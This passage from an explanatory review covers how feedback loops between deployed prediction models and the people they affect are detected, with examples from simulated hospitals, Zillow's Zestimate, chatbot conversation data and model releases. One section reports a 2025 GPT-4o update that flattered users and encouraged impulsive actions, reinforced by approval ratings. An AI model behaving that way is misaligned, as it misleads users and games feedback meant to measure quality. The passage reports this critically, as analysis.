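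One classifier labelled every case above zero as 1 and the rest as 0. ADWIN reliably detected the drift this classifier caused, except at the weakest setting. DDM missed it at every setting, because feedback need not raise the error rate and in these experiments could lower it. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of easy cases and 40 per cent of hard ones. If the two are equally common, its error rate is 25 per cent. If feedback then attracts easy cases until they make up 80 per cent of the stream, the error rate falls to 16 per cent.

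ADWIN's alarms didn't identify the cause of the drift. A recession can change the mix of loan applicants as much as a lender's own decisions can, and ADWIN would raise the same alarm for both. Gower-Winter and colleagues developed a checkerboard detector that can distinguish the two, but it is an intervention because it overrides some of the model's predictions.

Monitoring can also miss drift by starting too late. The threshold classifier eventually brought the stream to a stable state, like the lender's at 40 per cent, after which there was no drift to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed drift of this kind, so it is unclear which of the strengths they simulated are realistic.

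Monitoring only overall accuracy can miss a feedback loop that makes a bias worse, because accuracy can improve at the same time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes an image classifier that labelled part of its own future training data. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. Average accuracy rose by 2.4 per cent when the model labelled half of the samples and by 1.6 per cent when it labelled 80 per cent, because there were more data to learn from. The model's bias towards the label "dog" also grew, and grew faster when the model labelled more of the samples.

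### A simulated hospital

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the loop in which a prediction of death leads doctors to withhold treatment. They used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, in which about 10 per cent of the patients died. Whenever a simulated clinician trusted a wrong prediction of death, the simulation changed that patient's record from "survived" to "died" before the next round of training. Records of deaths that the model failed to predict stayed the same, because the researchers assumed that those patients would have died even with treatment.

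A small example shows how such a loop affects a hospital's statistics. Of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model. The model flags 60 of them, along with 180 of the 900 who would survive. The table compares three possibilities: the alerts change nothing, every false alarm leads to a death, or treatment after an alert saves half of the flagged patients who would have died.

| In the hospital's records | Alerts change nothing | False alarms lead to death | Alerts save lives |
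|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 | 70 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 60 | 240 | 30 |
| True positive rate (share of deaths that the model flagged) | 60% | 86% | 43% |
| False positive rate (share of survivors that the model flagged) | 20% | 0% | 23% |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 25% | 100% | 12.5% |

The model that kills patients has by far the best statistics, and the one that saves them has the worst.

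Adam and colleagues could detect the damage because they kept a separate test set whose labels the model never affected. They started a logistic regression model at a false positive rate of 20 per cent and updated it about 50 times. On the test set, the false positive rate kept rising, but the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, stayed level. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The updates left that order almost unchanged but moved the boundary between "will die" and "will survive", so the model wrongly predicted death for more survivors.

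After each update, the researchers reset the alert threshold to bring the false positive rate back to 20 per cent in the accumulated training records. Those records counted some survivors as deaths, so the true rate was higher. A real hospital that checked only those records would have seen 20 per cent each time. To detect the higher rate, it would need outcomes from patients whose care the model had not influenced.

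Some loops do show up in the AUC. In a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), feedback lowered the AUC so much that a version trained on 1996–97 data and never updated did better than one retrained every year. Without feedback, yearly retraining was clearly worthwhile.

The simulated clinicians' trust determined how many of the model's errors returned as training data. When they followed every prediction, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably. When they followed between 50 and 90 per cent of predictions, it grew more slowly, because trust is one of the factors multiplied to give the loop gain. Adam and colleagues also let trust fall as the false positive rate rose. This slowed the growth for an XGBoost model but not for a random forest. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, which lowered its false positive rate on the original training data. The clinicians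 judged the model on that data, so they trusted it more.

Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. In the table, recorded deaths almost triple, which a real hospital would surely notice. Their finding about retraining matters even for weaker loops. Earlier research on the same hospital had recommended retraining on the past year's data alone, because this adapted fastest to a new records system. With feedback, this method was among the worst they tried. An operator who responds to a drift alarm by retraining on the latest data may therefore strengthen the loop that caused the alarm.

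They also proposed a test that needs only the hospital's records. It compares the true positive rate before and after deployment. In the table, this rate rises from 60 to 86 per cent when false alarms lead to death. In their simulations, the test detected the loop after 20 to 440 new patients. With 1,000 patients in the original training data, it detected the loop before the model's actual false positive rate had risen noticeably. With 100, it needed 30 or 40 new patients, but by then the actual false positive rate had reached 25 to 46 per cent. The test assumes that nothing else has changed. If the hospital began admitting patients whose deaths were easier to predict, the true positive rate would rise without any feedback.

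### Evidence from working hospitals

The closest evidence from a live system comes from CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on medical wards at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports a clinician survey and chart review covering 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with later clinical action. This is consistent with the alerts affecting care, but clinicians may also agree most readily when a patient visibly needs treatment anyway.

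Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining, assuming that an alert had a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of saving the patient. The lowest figure was closest to what they saw on the wards. No single retraining changed the AUC by as much as 2 per cent, but the changes added up over time. The effect was much milder than the runaway growth in the earlier simulations. Because the retraining was simulated, the study did not observe a complete loop.

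Alerts like CHARTwatch's are supposed to prevent the outcome they predict, as in the last column of the table. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success, because the better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If clinicians usually do, apparently poor performance may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

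Few hospitals publish figures on how their models perform over time. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, found that about two-thirds of the studies carried out after implementation did not report how well the model performed in practice. Of the three that did, one reported an improvement and two reported marked declines. These results are hard to interpret because, as the table shows, performance can improve through a harmful feedback loop or decline through a helpful one.

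Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the size of the problem in simulations. When the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed true positive rate was off by about 40 per cent and the share of correct alerts by about 65 per cent, although the model itself had not changed. They offer a correction:

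share of correct alerts without the model's influence = observed share − (effect of the model on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the last column of the table, the alerts saved 30 of 1,000 patients, so the effect is −0.03. The model flagged 240 of the 1,000 patients, or 0.24. The corrected share is 0.125 + 0.03/0.24 = 0.25, which matches the first column.

Ansari and colleagues calculate the −0.03, which is not in the hospital's log, from the effect of the treatment on patients and the treatment rates before and after deployment. Estimating the treatment effect from ordinary records requires data on every confounder of treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that the hospital has them all. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the related point that once predictions affect outcomes, the quantity to monitor is causal,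 and the choice of quantity determines whether observational data are enough and which assumptions the operator needs.

Changes in clinicians' trust in a model make monitoring even harder. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) adapts the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small discrepancies until their total crosses a limit. Correcting for treatment requires knowing how likely each patient was to receive it, which is difficult to estimate while that trust is still developing. Ansari and colleagues note that in the paper's simulations the chart became less effective as trust increased, which is also when the bias gets worse.

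Hospitals and health services sometimes have to retrain despite these problems. Family doctors in Scotland could already see patients' risk scores for emergency admission when researchers were building the next version of the score. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that the doctors may have acted on the old scores and so changed the data used to build the new version. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data can remove useful signals, and lists separating ordinary drift from the model's own effects as an unsolved problem. Interactions between models make this harder. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation on intensive-care data in which models impaired other models as well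 as themselves. A team that monitors only its own model could not tell whether another model had caused such a decline.

### Usage and adherence

*Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) studies when a falling error might itself indicate a feedback loop. It simulates a website that estimates house prices. Buyers and sellers see the estimate, some of them settle on a price near it, and the sale enters the next training set. Usage, p, is the share of people who rely on the estimate. Their prices scatter around it with a variance of s times the model's mean squared error. The paper calls s adherence, although a smaller s means that people follow the estimate more closely. Everyone else pays the original price in the dataset.

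A rough calculation shows how the two numbers combine. Let V₀ be the model's mean squared error on the original prices and V its error on the current records. If retraining does not otherwise change the estimates,

next V = p·s·V + (1 − p)·V₀

so the product p·s is the loop gain for the squared error. When it is below 1, V settles at V₀·(1 − p)/(1 − p·s). With p = 0.7 and s = 0.3, this is 0.38·V₀. The recorded error has fallen by 62 per cent, although the model has learned nothing new about houses.

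Khritankov concludes that a loop is possible if p can exceed 0.5 and s can be below 1. In the rough formula, people who use the estimate add as much scatter as the original prices had when s = 1, and p determines how far the error falls. The real limits depend on the model. At p = 0.75, a linear model's fit to the records became nearly perfect for any s below 1.25, but the fit of a model built from boosted decision trees did so only for s below 0.5.

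The same study's checklist advises developers to find out whether the training data come from people who rely on the predictions, estimate p and s, and test for a loop in a simulation before release. After release, they can track a simple baseline model and treat steady improvement as a warning. Khritankov justifies this last step with the "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns average performance over all possible problems. The theorem does not rule out one housing market becoming easier to predict, so a falling error is a reason to investigate but does not establish a loop.

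Inferring p and s from sales records is also difficult, because a close match between prices and estimates doesn't show that buyers followed the estimates. A log of who saw the estimates would help, but people who look them up may differ from those who don't.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, developed the theory further. They treat each round of predicting and retraining as a rule that turns one distribution of data into the next:

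f(t+1) = D_t(f(t))

Here f(t) is the distribution in round t, and D_t covers everything that happens in that round, from sampling the data to users' responses. Applied to the model's errors, the main theorem gives sufficient conditions for them all to shrink to zero in the long run, and sufficient conditions for them to spread out without limit.

Veprikov and colleagues tested the theory on two synthetic datasets with linear models. When everyone followed the predictions exactly (p = 1, s = 0), the errors shrank towards zero. When everyone used them but followed them very loosely (p = 1, s = 3), the errors kept spreading. With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, the errors hardly changed. The rough formula above gives the same three results.

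Veprikov and colleagues also examined whether a short record is enough to predict the long run. If every round works the same way, the theory predicts that a measure of how tightly the errors cluster will follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It did in one version of the simulation, except in some runs where the line had two separate straight parts. In the other version, where the model trained on a sliding window of recent data, the line fitted poorly. They describe their hypotheses here as partially confirmed. Many deployed systems also train on recent data, so extending an early trend would be risky.

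### Granger causality and PCMCI

Lag-based causal methods use the order of events to look for each arrow of a loop separately. The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known test in 1969. To apply it to the search engine, an analyst first forecasts each day's clicks from earlier clicks alone, then adds earlier scores to the forecast:

clicks(t) = a·clicks(t−1) + noise

clicks(t) = a·clicks(t−1) + c·score(t−1) + noise

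In practice the analyst uses data from several earlier days. If adding past scores to past clicks improves the forecast of clicks by more than chance would explain, the scores "Granger-cause" the clicks. The analyst then swaps the variables to test whether past clicks help to forecast scores. Both tests must be positive to provide evidence of a loop.

Granger causality concerns forecasting, and it implies a real effect only if the analyst has included every common cause. An earthquake might raise a page's score on Monday, because the classifier uses the headline, and raise its clicks on Tuesday, as more people hear the news. Monday's score would then help to forecast Tuesday's clicks even if the search engine never used it. The lasting differences between people in the opening example are also a hidden common cause.

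The test can also miss a real effect. If the classifier computes the score by a fixed linear formula from clicks that are already in the forecast, adding the score provides no new information. The analyst then cannot estimate c, however large it is, because of the lack of overlap described in the previous section.

With many variables, testing pairs in this way produces false links, while putting every past value into one forecast makes real links hard to detect. Jakob Runge and colleagues introduced a method called PCMCI in 2019 to deal with this. It has two stages:

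1. For each variable, the algorithm starts with all earlier values of all variables as possible causes. It removes any whose connection with the variable disappears once it accounts for some of the others.
2. It tests each possible link again. To test whether Monday's score affects Tuesday's clicks, it holds constant the other likely causes of Tuesday's clicks and the likely causes of Monday's score. This second precaution reduces the false alarms that arise when variables change slowly.

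In a causal graph with dated variables, a feedback loop appears as a path from scores to later clicks and another from clicks to later scores.

PCMCI still assumes that the data include all common causes. It also assumes that no two effects cancel exactly, but a strong balancing loop can come close to this. For example, a thermostat can keep a room's temperature almost constant whatever the weather. The causal relationships must also stay the same throughout the record, but each retraining may change how clicks affect scores. A later version, LPCMCI, allows for hidden causes, but its graph may leave some links undecided.

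### Sampling more slowly than the loop

Lag-based methods need records at least as frequent as the steps of the loop. Suppose that scores and clicks affect each other with a delay of one hour:

score(t) = 0.8·clicks(t−1) + noise

clicks(t) = 0.5·score(t−1) + noise

The loop gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Hourly records show both effects clearly. But if the log keeps only every second hour, substituting one equation into the other gives

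score(t) = 0.4·score(t−2) + noise

clicks(t) = 0.4·clicks(t−2) + noise

Each variable now seems to depend only on its own past. If the hourly noise terms are independent, the two series in the log are uncorrelated, and a Granger test would find no link in either direction. With a reading every third hour, the links reappear, but at 0.32 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. An analyst who didn't know the true delay could conclude that there was no loop, or find one and badly underestimate its strength.

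Daily averages cause a different problem because they put both effects in a single row of the log. Basic PCMCI assumes that no effects occur within a time step. An extension, PCMCI+, allows them but still cannot represent a loop that closes within one step. Representing such a loop requires cyclic causal discovery, which does not rely on time order.

Slow loops are hard to identify because monitoring captures few cycles, even when it collects a lot of data. A hospital that retrains its model once a year may record thousands of patients in five years, but it will have used those records to retrain the model only five times.

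## Can a model update serve as a natural experiment?

A model update can change outputs abruptly, while the people who use them and the world around them mostly change gradually. If people's behaviour also changes abruptly just after the update, the new outputs are a more likely cause than a slow trend. *Algometrics* (2026), a theoretical paper on forecasting, proves for a simple linear model that variation in a system's actions is enough to estimate the feedback if it comes from outside the system.

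An update changes the model, so by itself it can show only how the model affects people, which is one half of a feedback loop. It can't show whether their behaviour changes the next model.

### How an update becomes an instrument

Comparing behaviour before and after an update is not enough, because other things happen in the same month. But an update rarely changes every output by the same amount. Suppose a new version of a house-price model raises its estimates by 6 per cent for homes with a garage and by 2 per cent for homes without one. Sellers of homes with a garage then ask 5 per cent more than before, and other sellers ask 2 per cent more. A rising market could explain part of both increases, but it cancels out in a comparison of the two groups:

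effect of the estimate = (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75

Each extra 1 per cent on the estimate adds 0.75 per cent to the asking price. The instrument is whether a house both has a garage and was listed after the update. Garages always add value, and prices often rise over time, but buyers and sellers have no obvious reason to start valuing garages more on the day the software changes.

With dozens of characteristics, analysts make the same comparison using two regressions, a method called two-stage least squares:

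1. Predict each home's estimate from its characteristics, letting the weight on each characteristic change at the update.
2. Regress asking prices on these predicted estimates, controlling for the characteristics themselves, the neighbourhood, and the city and date.

The second regression controls for the lasting value of a garage and for anything that moves a whole city's prices at once, so the remaining variation in the predicted estimates comes from the change in the software.

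### Zillow's house-price estimate

Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used this method to study the Zestimate, the market value estimate that the property website Zillow shows for about 104 million American homes. They collected data from the site on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that owners put up for sale.

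Zillow's chart of past values doesn't show the estimates visitors saw at the time, because Zillow produces it by running its current algorithm on old data. The researchers therefore needed their own copies of the estimates. The charts still helped them date the updates, since past values normally stay fixed but changed for most homes in April and October 2019. Zillow announced another update in June, but the charts did not change then.

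| Effect of a 1% higher estimate | Main result | About a month either side of each update | Leaving out the June update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking price | +0.733% | +0.579% | +0.741% |
| Sale price, for a given asking price | +0.081% | +0.097% | +0.054% (not significant) |

The effect on asking prices is large in every version. The main result uses listings from all of 2019, but the narrower window is more credible because tastes had less time to change. In that window, an ordinary regression without the instrument gives 0.641, which is not significantly different from the 0.579 with the instrument. Over the whole year, the ordinary regression gives 0.639, less than the 0.733 with the instrument. Fu and colleagues suggest that renovations could explain this difference. A seller who has just renovated asks for more, but Zillow has no data on the work, so its estimate stays low.

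The effect on sale prices is much less certain. It is based on two of the updates and on 1,059 sales, all in Boston and Pittsburgh because Texas does not require sale prices to be public. To know which estimate buyers saw, the researchers kept only homes whose estimate they had collected within three days of listing and before the sale was pending. When they allowed five days, the effect more than doubled, to 0.181. In the main analysis, the estimate had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or the time it took.

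A later study by Fu and four other researchers, announced in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), also examined how the estimate affects the market. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, it found that estimates that are too low may reduce sale prices and that estimates that are too high can make homes take longer to sell. These findings are consistent with the estimate having a real effect on buyers. On average, though, both buyers and sellers gained from having the estimate.

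The instrument is invalid if people changed how they value a home's characteristics in the same way, and at exactly the same time, as the algorithm did. For example, families might start paying more for an extra bedroom in June, because they want to move before the school year, just as the June update gives bedrooms more weight. An analyst would then mistake the school calendar's effect on prices for an effect of the estimate. The same kind of error would occur if Zillow released an update because it had noticed a sudden change in tastes, or if estate agents' own valuation software changed in the same week. A gradual change in tastes would bias the result less, particularly in the narrow window.

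Even if the update is a valid instrument, the figure of 0.733 describes what happens when the estimates of similar homes rise together. An update that raises the estimate for one home with a garage also raises the estimates for similar homes nearby, which the seller can look at too. An error in a single home's estimate may have a smaller effect.

### From prices back to the estimate

The updates cannot show whether prices affect the estimate, because they change the estimate first. As evidence that prices do affect it, Fu and colleagues rely mainly on Zillow's statement that its algorithm uses asking prices and past sales. Their data are consistent with this statement. Just after a home is listed, the ratio of the estimate to the asking price jumps and varies less from home to home. The estimate then approaches the sale price as the sale nears completion.

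Zillow and the seller might instead have learned the same news about the market at the same time. To check this, the researchers compared homes whose pages they happened to collect one day after listing with homes whose pages they collected one day before. News about the market should affect both groups in much the same way, but Zillow could have used the asking price only for the homes already listed. A 1 per cent higher asking price went with a 0.539 per cent higher estimate one day before listing and a 0.565 per cent higher estimate one day after.

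The difference of 0.026 is statistically significant, but it is small compared with the association that existed before the listing. If Zillow sometimes takes longer than a day to update an estimate, the comparison will understate the effect. Zillow's description is the better evidence, because the company knows which data its program reads.

For an error to spread, prices must also affect the estimates of other homes. Zillow says that it values a home using the prices of similar homes that were recently on the market. Fu and colleagues could see some of these comparable homes on each page, but in their simulation they assumed how much prices affect other homes' estimates.

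### One error's path round the loop

The simulation contains 10,000 comparable homes. If the estimate had no influence, each would go on sale at 102 and sell for 100. Fu and colleagues add the influence of the estimate with three rules:

asking price = 102 + 0.733 × (estimate − 100)

updated estimate = estimate + 0.565 × (asking price − 102)

sale price = 100 + 0.081 × (updated estimate − 100)

Suppose an error raises every estimate from 100 to 120. A seller now asks 116.7. Zillow's model treats the higher asking price as evidence that the home is worth more and raises its estimate to 128.3, so the error grows at this step. Buyers respond only weakly, and the home sells for 102.3.

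The simulation values homes that are not for sale by scaling asking prices down by the usual ratio of 100 to 102, which gives 114.4 here, and averaging the result with sale prices. If the two are weighted equally, the next estimate is about 108.3. The error has shrunk from 20 to 8.3, so the loop gain is about 0.42. The next two passes reduce the error to 3.5 and then 1.4.

In the full simulation, homes come up for sale and find buyers at random, and some stay on the market for months at the wrong price. When the researchers disturbed the estimates, prices took about 60 simulated weeks to return to normal. When they disturbed sale prices instead, the recovery took about 20 weeks. They say errors fade because each estimated effect is below 1 and because errors for individual homes tend to cancel when the algorithm averages over many homes. Zillow also seems more likely to hide an estimate that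 disagrees strongly with the asking price, which speeds up the recovery.

However, the simulation's rule for the sale price ignores the asking price, which could matter because buyers usually negotiate from it. In the regression that produced the 0.081, a 1 per cent higher asking price went with a 0.939 per cent higher sale price. That figure is not a causal estimate, because the researchers had no separate instrument for the asking price. If it were, the home in the example would sell for about 116 instead of 102, the next estimate would be about 115, and the loop gain would be about 0.75. Errors would still fade, but a lasting bias in the estimates would grow to about four times its original size, compared with 1.7 times at a gain of 0.42.

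The weak result of the timing comparison matters much less, because replacing 0.565 with 0.026 only changes the next estimate in the example from 108.3 to 108.0.

Fu and colleagues also looked for fading errors in real prices, using the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Owners who had listed their homes in the previous month had already set their asking prices, so the ratio of sale price to asking price for these homes showed how the shock had affected local demand. After adjusting for home and area characteristics and the area's 2019 ratio, they compared zip codes where the ratio was unexpectedly high with those where it was unexpectedly low.

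Among homes listed in May and June, asking prices were about 4.3 per cent higher in the zip codes with the favourable shock. The gap was 4.9 per cent in July and August, 2.7 per cent in September and October, and 2.3 per cent at the end of the year. The last two figures are not statistically significant.

The fall from 4.9 to 2.3 is some evidence against runaway growth, but the standard errors are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so it could be chance. A temporary demand shock would also fade if Zillow did not exist, so the pandemic test cannot show that the loop is real or measure its gain. The evidence for the loop comes from the updates and Zillow's account of its inputs.

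### Kinks in ChatGPT conversations

An update can also act slowly. Someone who talks to a new version of a chatbot will probably not change their opinions on the first day, but the conversations may add up over several months. The regression kink design therefore looks for a sudden change in a trend instead of a jump:

1. Plot the outcome over time and mark the date of the update.
2. Fit one smooth curve to the data before that date and another to the data after it.
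3. Compare the slopes of the two curves at the date itself.

If an outcome was falling by 0.01 a month just before the update and by 0.03 a month just after, the kink, or change in slope, is −0.02. A steady influence, such as a slowly growing number of users, affects both slopes equally and so does not change the kink. The method assumes that nothing else changes the outcome's slope on that date.

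In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) applied this design to WildChat, a set of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models through a third-party website. The data cover 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. The researchers suspected that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and gradually narrow the range of ideas people express.

To measure that range, they used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. For any two concepts, there is a smallest branch that contains both. Their main measure averages over random pairs of concepts from users' messages:

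diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size)

Suppose the tree holds a million concepts. Diversity is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis uses only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

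The data allowed tests at three version changes, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. On other measures, the results for the last GPT-3.5-turbo change were mixed, and on one of them the trend turned upwards, though not significantly. The dates are when the website switched versions, usually some time after OpenAI released them, which helps separate the effect of the new model from that of news coverage of its release.

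The trends over the whole year are less consistent. Diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in their messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Users may have given different tasks to the two models, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on these subjects.

A shift in who uses the website could also change the trend, so the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and tested whether each person's diversity was lower after more updates, controlling for the date, language and other factors. The estimates were negative on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The p-value was 0.07 on the main measure and 0.98 on another.

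All six measures cover largely the same conversations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. The test also checks for a lasting drop after each update, not the change in slope used in the kink design, so it is not simply the kink test repeated on individuals.

Even if the kinks are real, they may have little to do with beliefs. A model version that handles long documents better might lead people to paste in many similar essays, which would make their messages less diverse without any change in their opinions. Qiu and colleagues describe the kinks as early-stage evidence and say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

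The larger gap is that the kinks bear only on the model's effect on its users, so the effect of user data on the model remains an assumption. Qiu and colleagues read a kink as a sign of both effects, because each new version had learned from more recent human data. But their analysis does not vary the training data, and the same kink could appear if OpenAI's staff had made the new version blander by hand. OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations at all, and the researchers assume only that these resemble the conversations of ChatGPT users in general.

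The mathematical model in the same paper shows why this matters. One chatbot learns from N − 1 people, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. The group becomes permanently stuck on a false belief if

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is a loop gain. With 100 people, it exceeds the threshold when the weights are just above 0.1. If the chatbot learns nothing from its users, λ₁ is zero and nobody gets stuck, however much people trust it. An update can help to estimate λ₂, but λ₁ has to be estimated another way.

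### User ratings and GPT-4o

Developers know what they train on, so their disclosures can supply evidence that user records lack. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

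A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the mechanism. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, their ratings probably amplified the shift.

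This is much more direct evidence than the WildChat kinks that user data changed a model, but it does not measure the size of the effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the company had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these ratings.

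Users were rating ChatGPT's earlier answers, so this path leads from the model's outputs to its later outputs. Whether it forms a reinforcing loop depends on whether a more agreeable model makes users reward agreement more. The episode was too short to tell, because OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

An experiment reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some evidence about the effect on users. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. Those who consulted an ordinary GPT chatbot became 5.4 points more confident in their guesses, on average, but those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule discovered it nearly five times as often. The experiment did not examine how people whose beliefs had been affected by the chatbot would later rate a chatbot's answers.

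### When users know about the update

Major chatbot releases make the news, whereas few homeowners would have noticed when Zillow changed its algorithm. In *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, Tribbia (2026) explains that this publicity makes releases difficult to use as natural experiments. Marketing campaigns and press coverage begin at the same time as the new version, so they may be the cause of a jump in use. If everyone receives the new version at once, there is also no one left on the old one for comparison.

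Tribbia proposes comparing people who use the same version for different tasks, much as the Zillow study compares homes with different characteristics. Each person's exposure to quality is an average over tasks:

quality experienced = sum of (share of use spent on a task × the model's quality at that task)

The shares come from the weeks before the update because people may afterwards move towards the tasks at which the model has improved. In synthetic data with a known effect, Tribbia recovered 81 to 88 per cent of the effect using pre-update shares, compared with 62 per cent using current shares.

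The method has not yet been tested on real users, and its main assumption could easily fail with them. Programmers and novelists may differ in how their use of a chatbot changes over time, regardless of the model's quality. Because the method makes its comparison within one version, even a lasting difference between the two groups could look like an effect of quality unless the control variables account for it.

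The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of a model from those of its launch. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025) treats the release as a natural experiment and finds that users' comments became more negative afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examines a forum for people with AI companions and estimates the immediate jump separately from the change in trend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) checks a window of only about nine days around releases and finds a pattern similar to the longer-term one. A short window helps rule out slow trends, but it still includes both the announcement and the new model.

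*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, the backlash was severe enough that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. People's reactions changed the system's later output through a decision by its managers, which an analyst who looked only at training data would have missed.

### Taking a model away and giving it back

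A release is more informative if the developer or a government later reverses it. A confounder could explain an effect that appears, disappears and returns only if it started and stopped on the same dates as the model.

Hua (2026) used such a reversal in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it for 19 days. Hua compared 297 programmers who had used the model with 8,908 who used an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout. Hua measured the share of each group's pull requests, or proposed code changes, that were merged into a project within a week.

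The suspension strongly affected which model people used. Fable 5 appeared in 82 per cent of the first group's pull requests before the suspension, under 1 per cent during it and 27 per cent afterwards. The share of successful pull requests was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Across five ordinary upgrades, the share changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2.

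This outcome had little room to improve. About 93 per cent of the first group's pull requests had succeeded before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample from the study, programmers had approved 95 per cent of the changes themselves. One of the upgrades shows how the assumption behind these studies can fail. In the week after the release of Claude Opus 4.7, a fault in Anthropic's coding tool affected both the new model and the old one. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison could have mistaken the fault's effects for the new model's.

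Hua's study of productivity tests only the model's effect on its users. For a feedback loop, the content of the code may matter more than whether a project accepts it, because later models can learn from published code. Two models could have the same success rate and still add different kinds of code to public projects.

### Words that date a model

Updates leave traces in writing that might help researchers follow an effect further around the feedback loop. *Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic papers, notes that newer models have stopped using words such as "delve" and "intricate", which people once considered typical of ChatGPT. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a similar turnover in Korean, where several words peaked in 2024 and 2025 and then declined while others kept rising. In tests of five models, word choice depended more on a model's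 year than on the company that made it. The paper treats this as consistent with an effect of model generations, but not as proof of one.

*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) proposes using abrupt changes of model version to test whether people pick up language from chatbots. If they do, their own writing or speech should sometimes change too, after a delay. Journal abstracts are poor material for this test because authors can paste in a chatbot's sentences. When a word disappears from abstracts soon after it disappears from the models' output, the most likely explanation is that the models wrote those passages. Researchers would need speech, or writing produced without a chatbot, to find out whether people had also changed.

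## Can cyclic causal discovery find loops in observational data?

Cyclic causal discovery takes a table of records, such as one row per web page with its average score and clicks, and infers a causal graph that may contain loops. Unlike a natural experiment, it doesn't require anyone to change the system. It also doesn't use the order of events, which makes it attractive for logs of daily averages, where both halves of a loop fall within one row. But it requires strong assumptions about how the system behaves and what kind of randomness drives it.

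### Loops at equilibrium

Many of these methods start from a linear model:

X = BX + noise

Here X is the list of variables in one row, and each entry of the matrix B is the direct effect of one variable on another. Each variable also has its own noise, which stands for everything outside the list that affects it. The variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones if and only if there are no loops.

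The equation seems to say that two variables cause each other at the same instant. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, a review of the field, explains it as the end of a process. Give each page a fixed amount of noise and apply the equation over and over:

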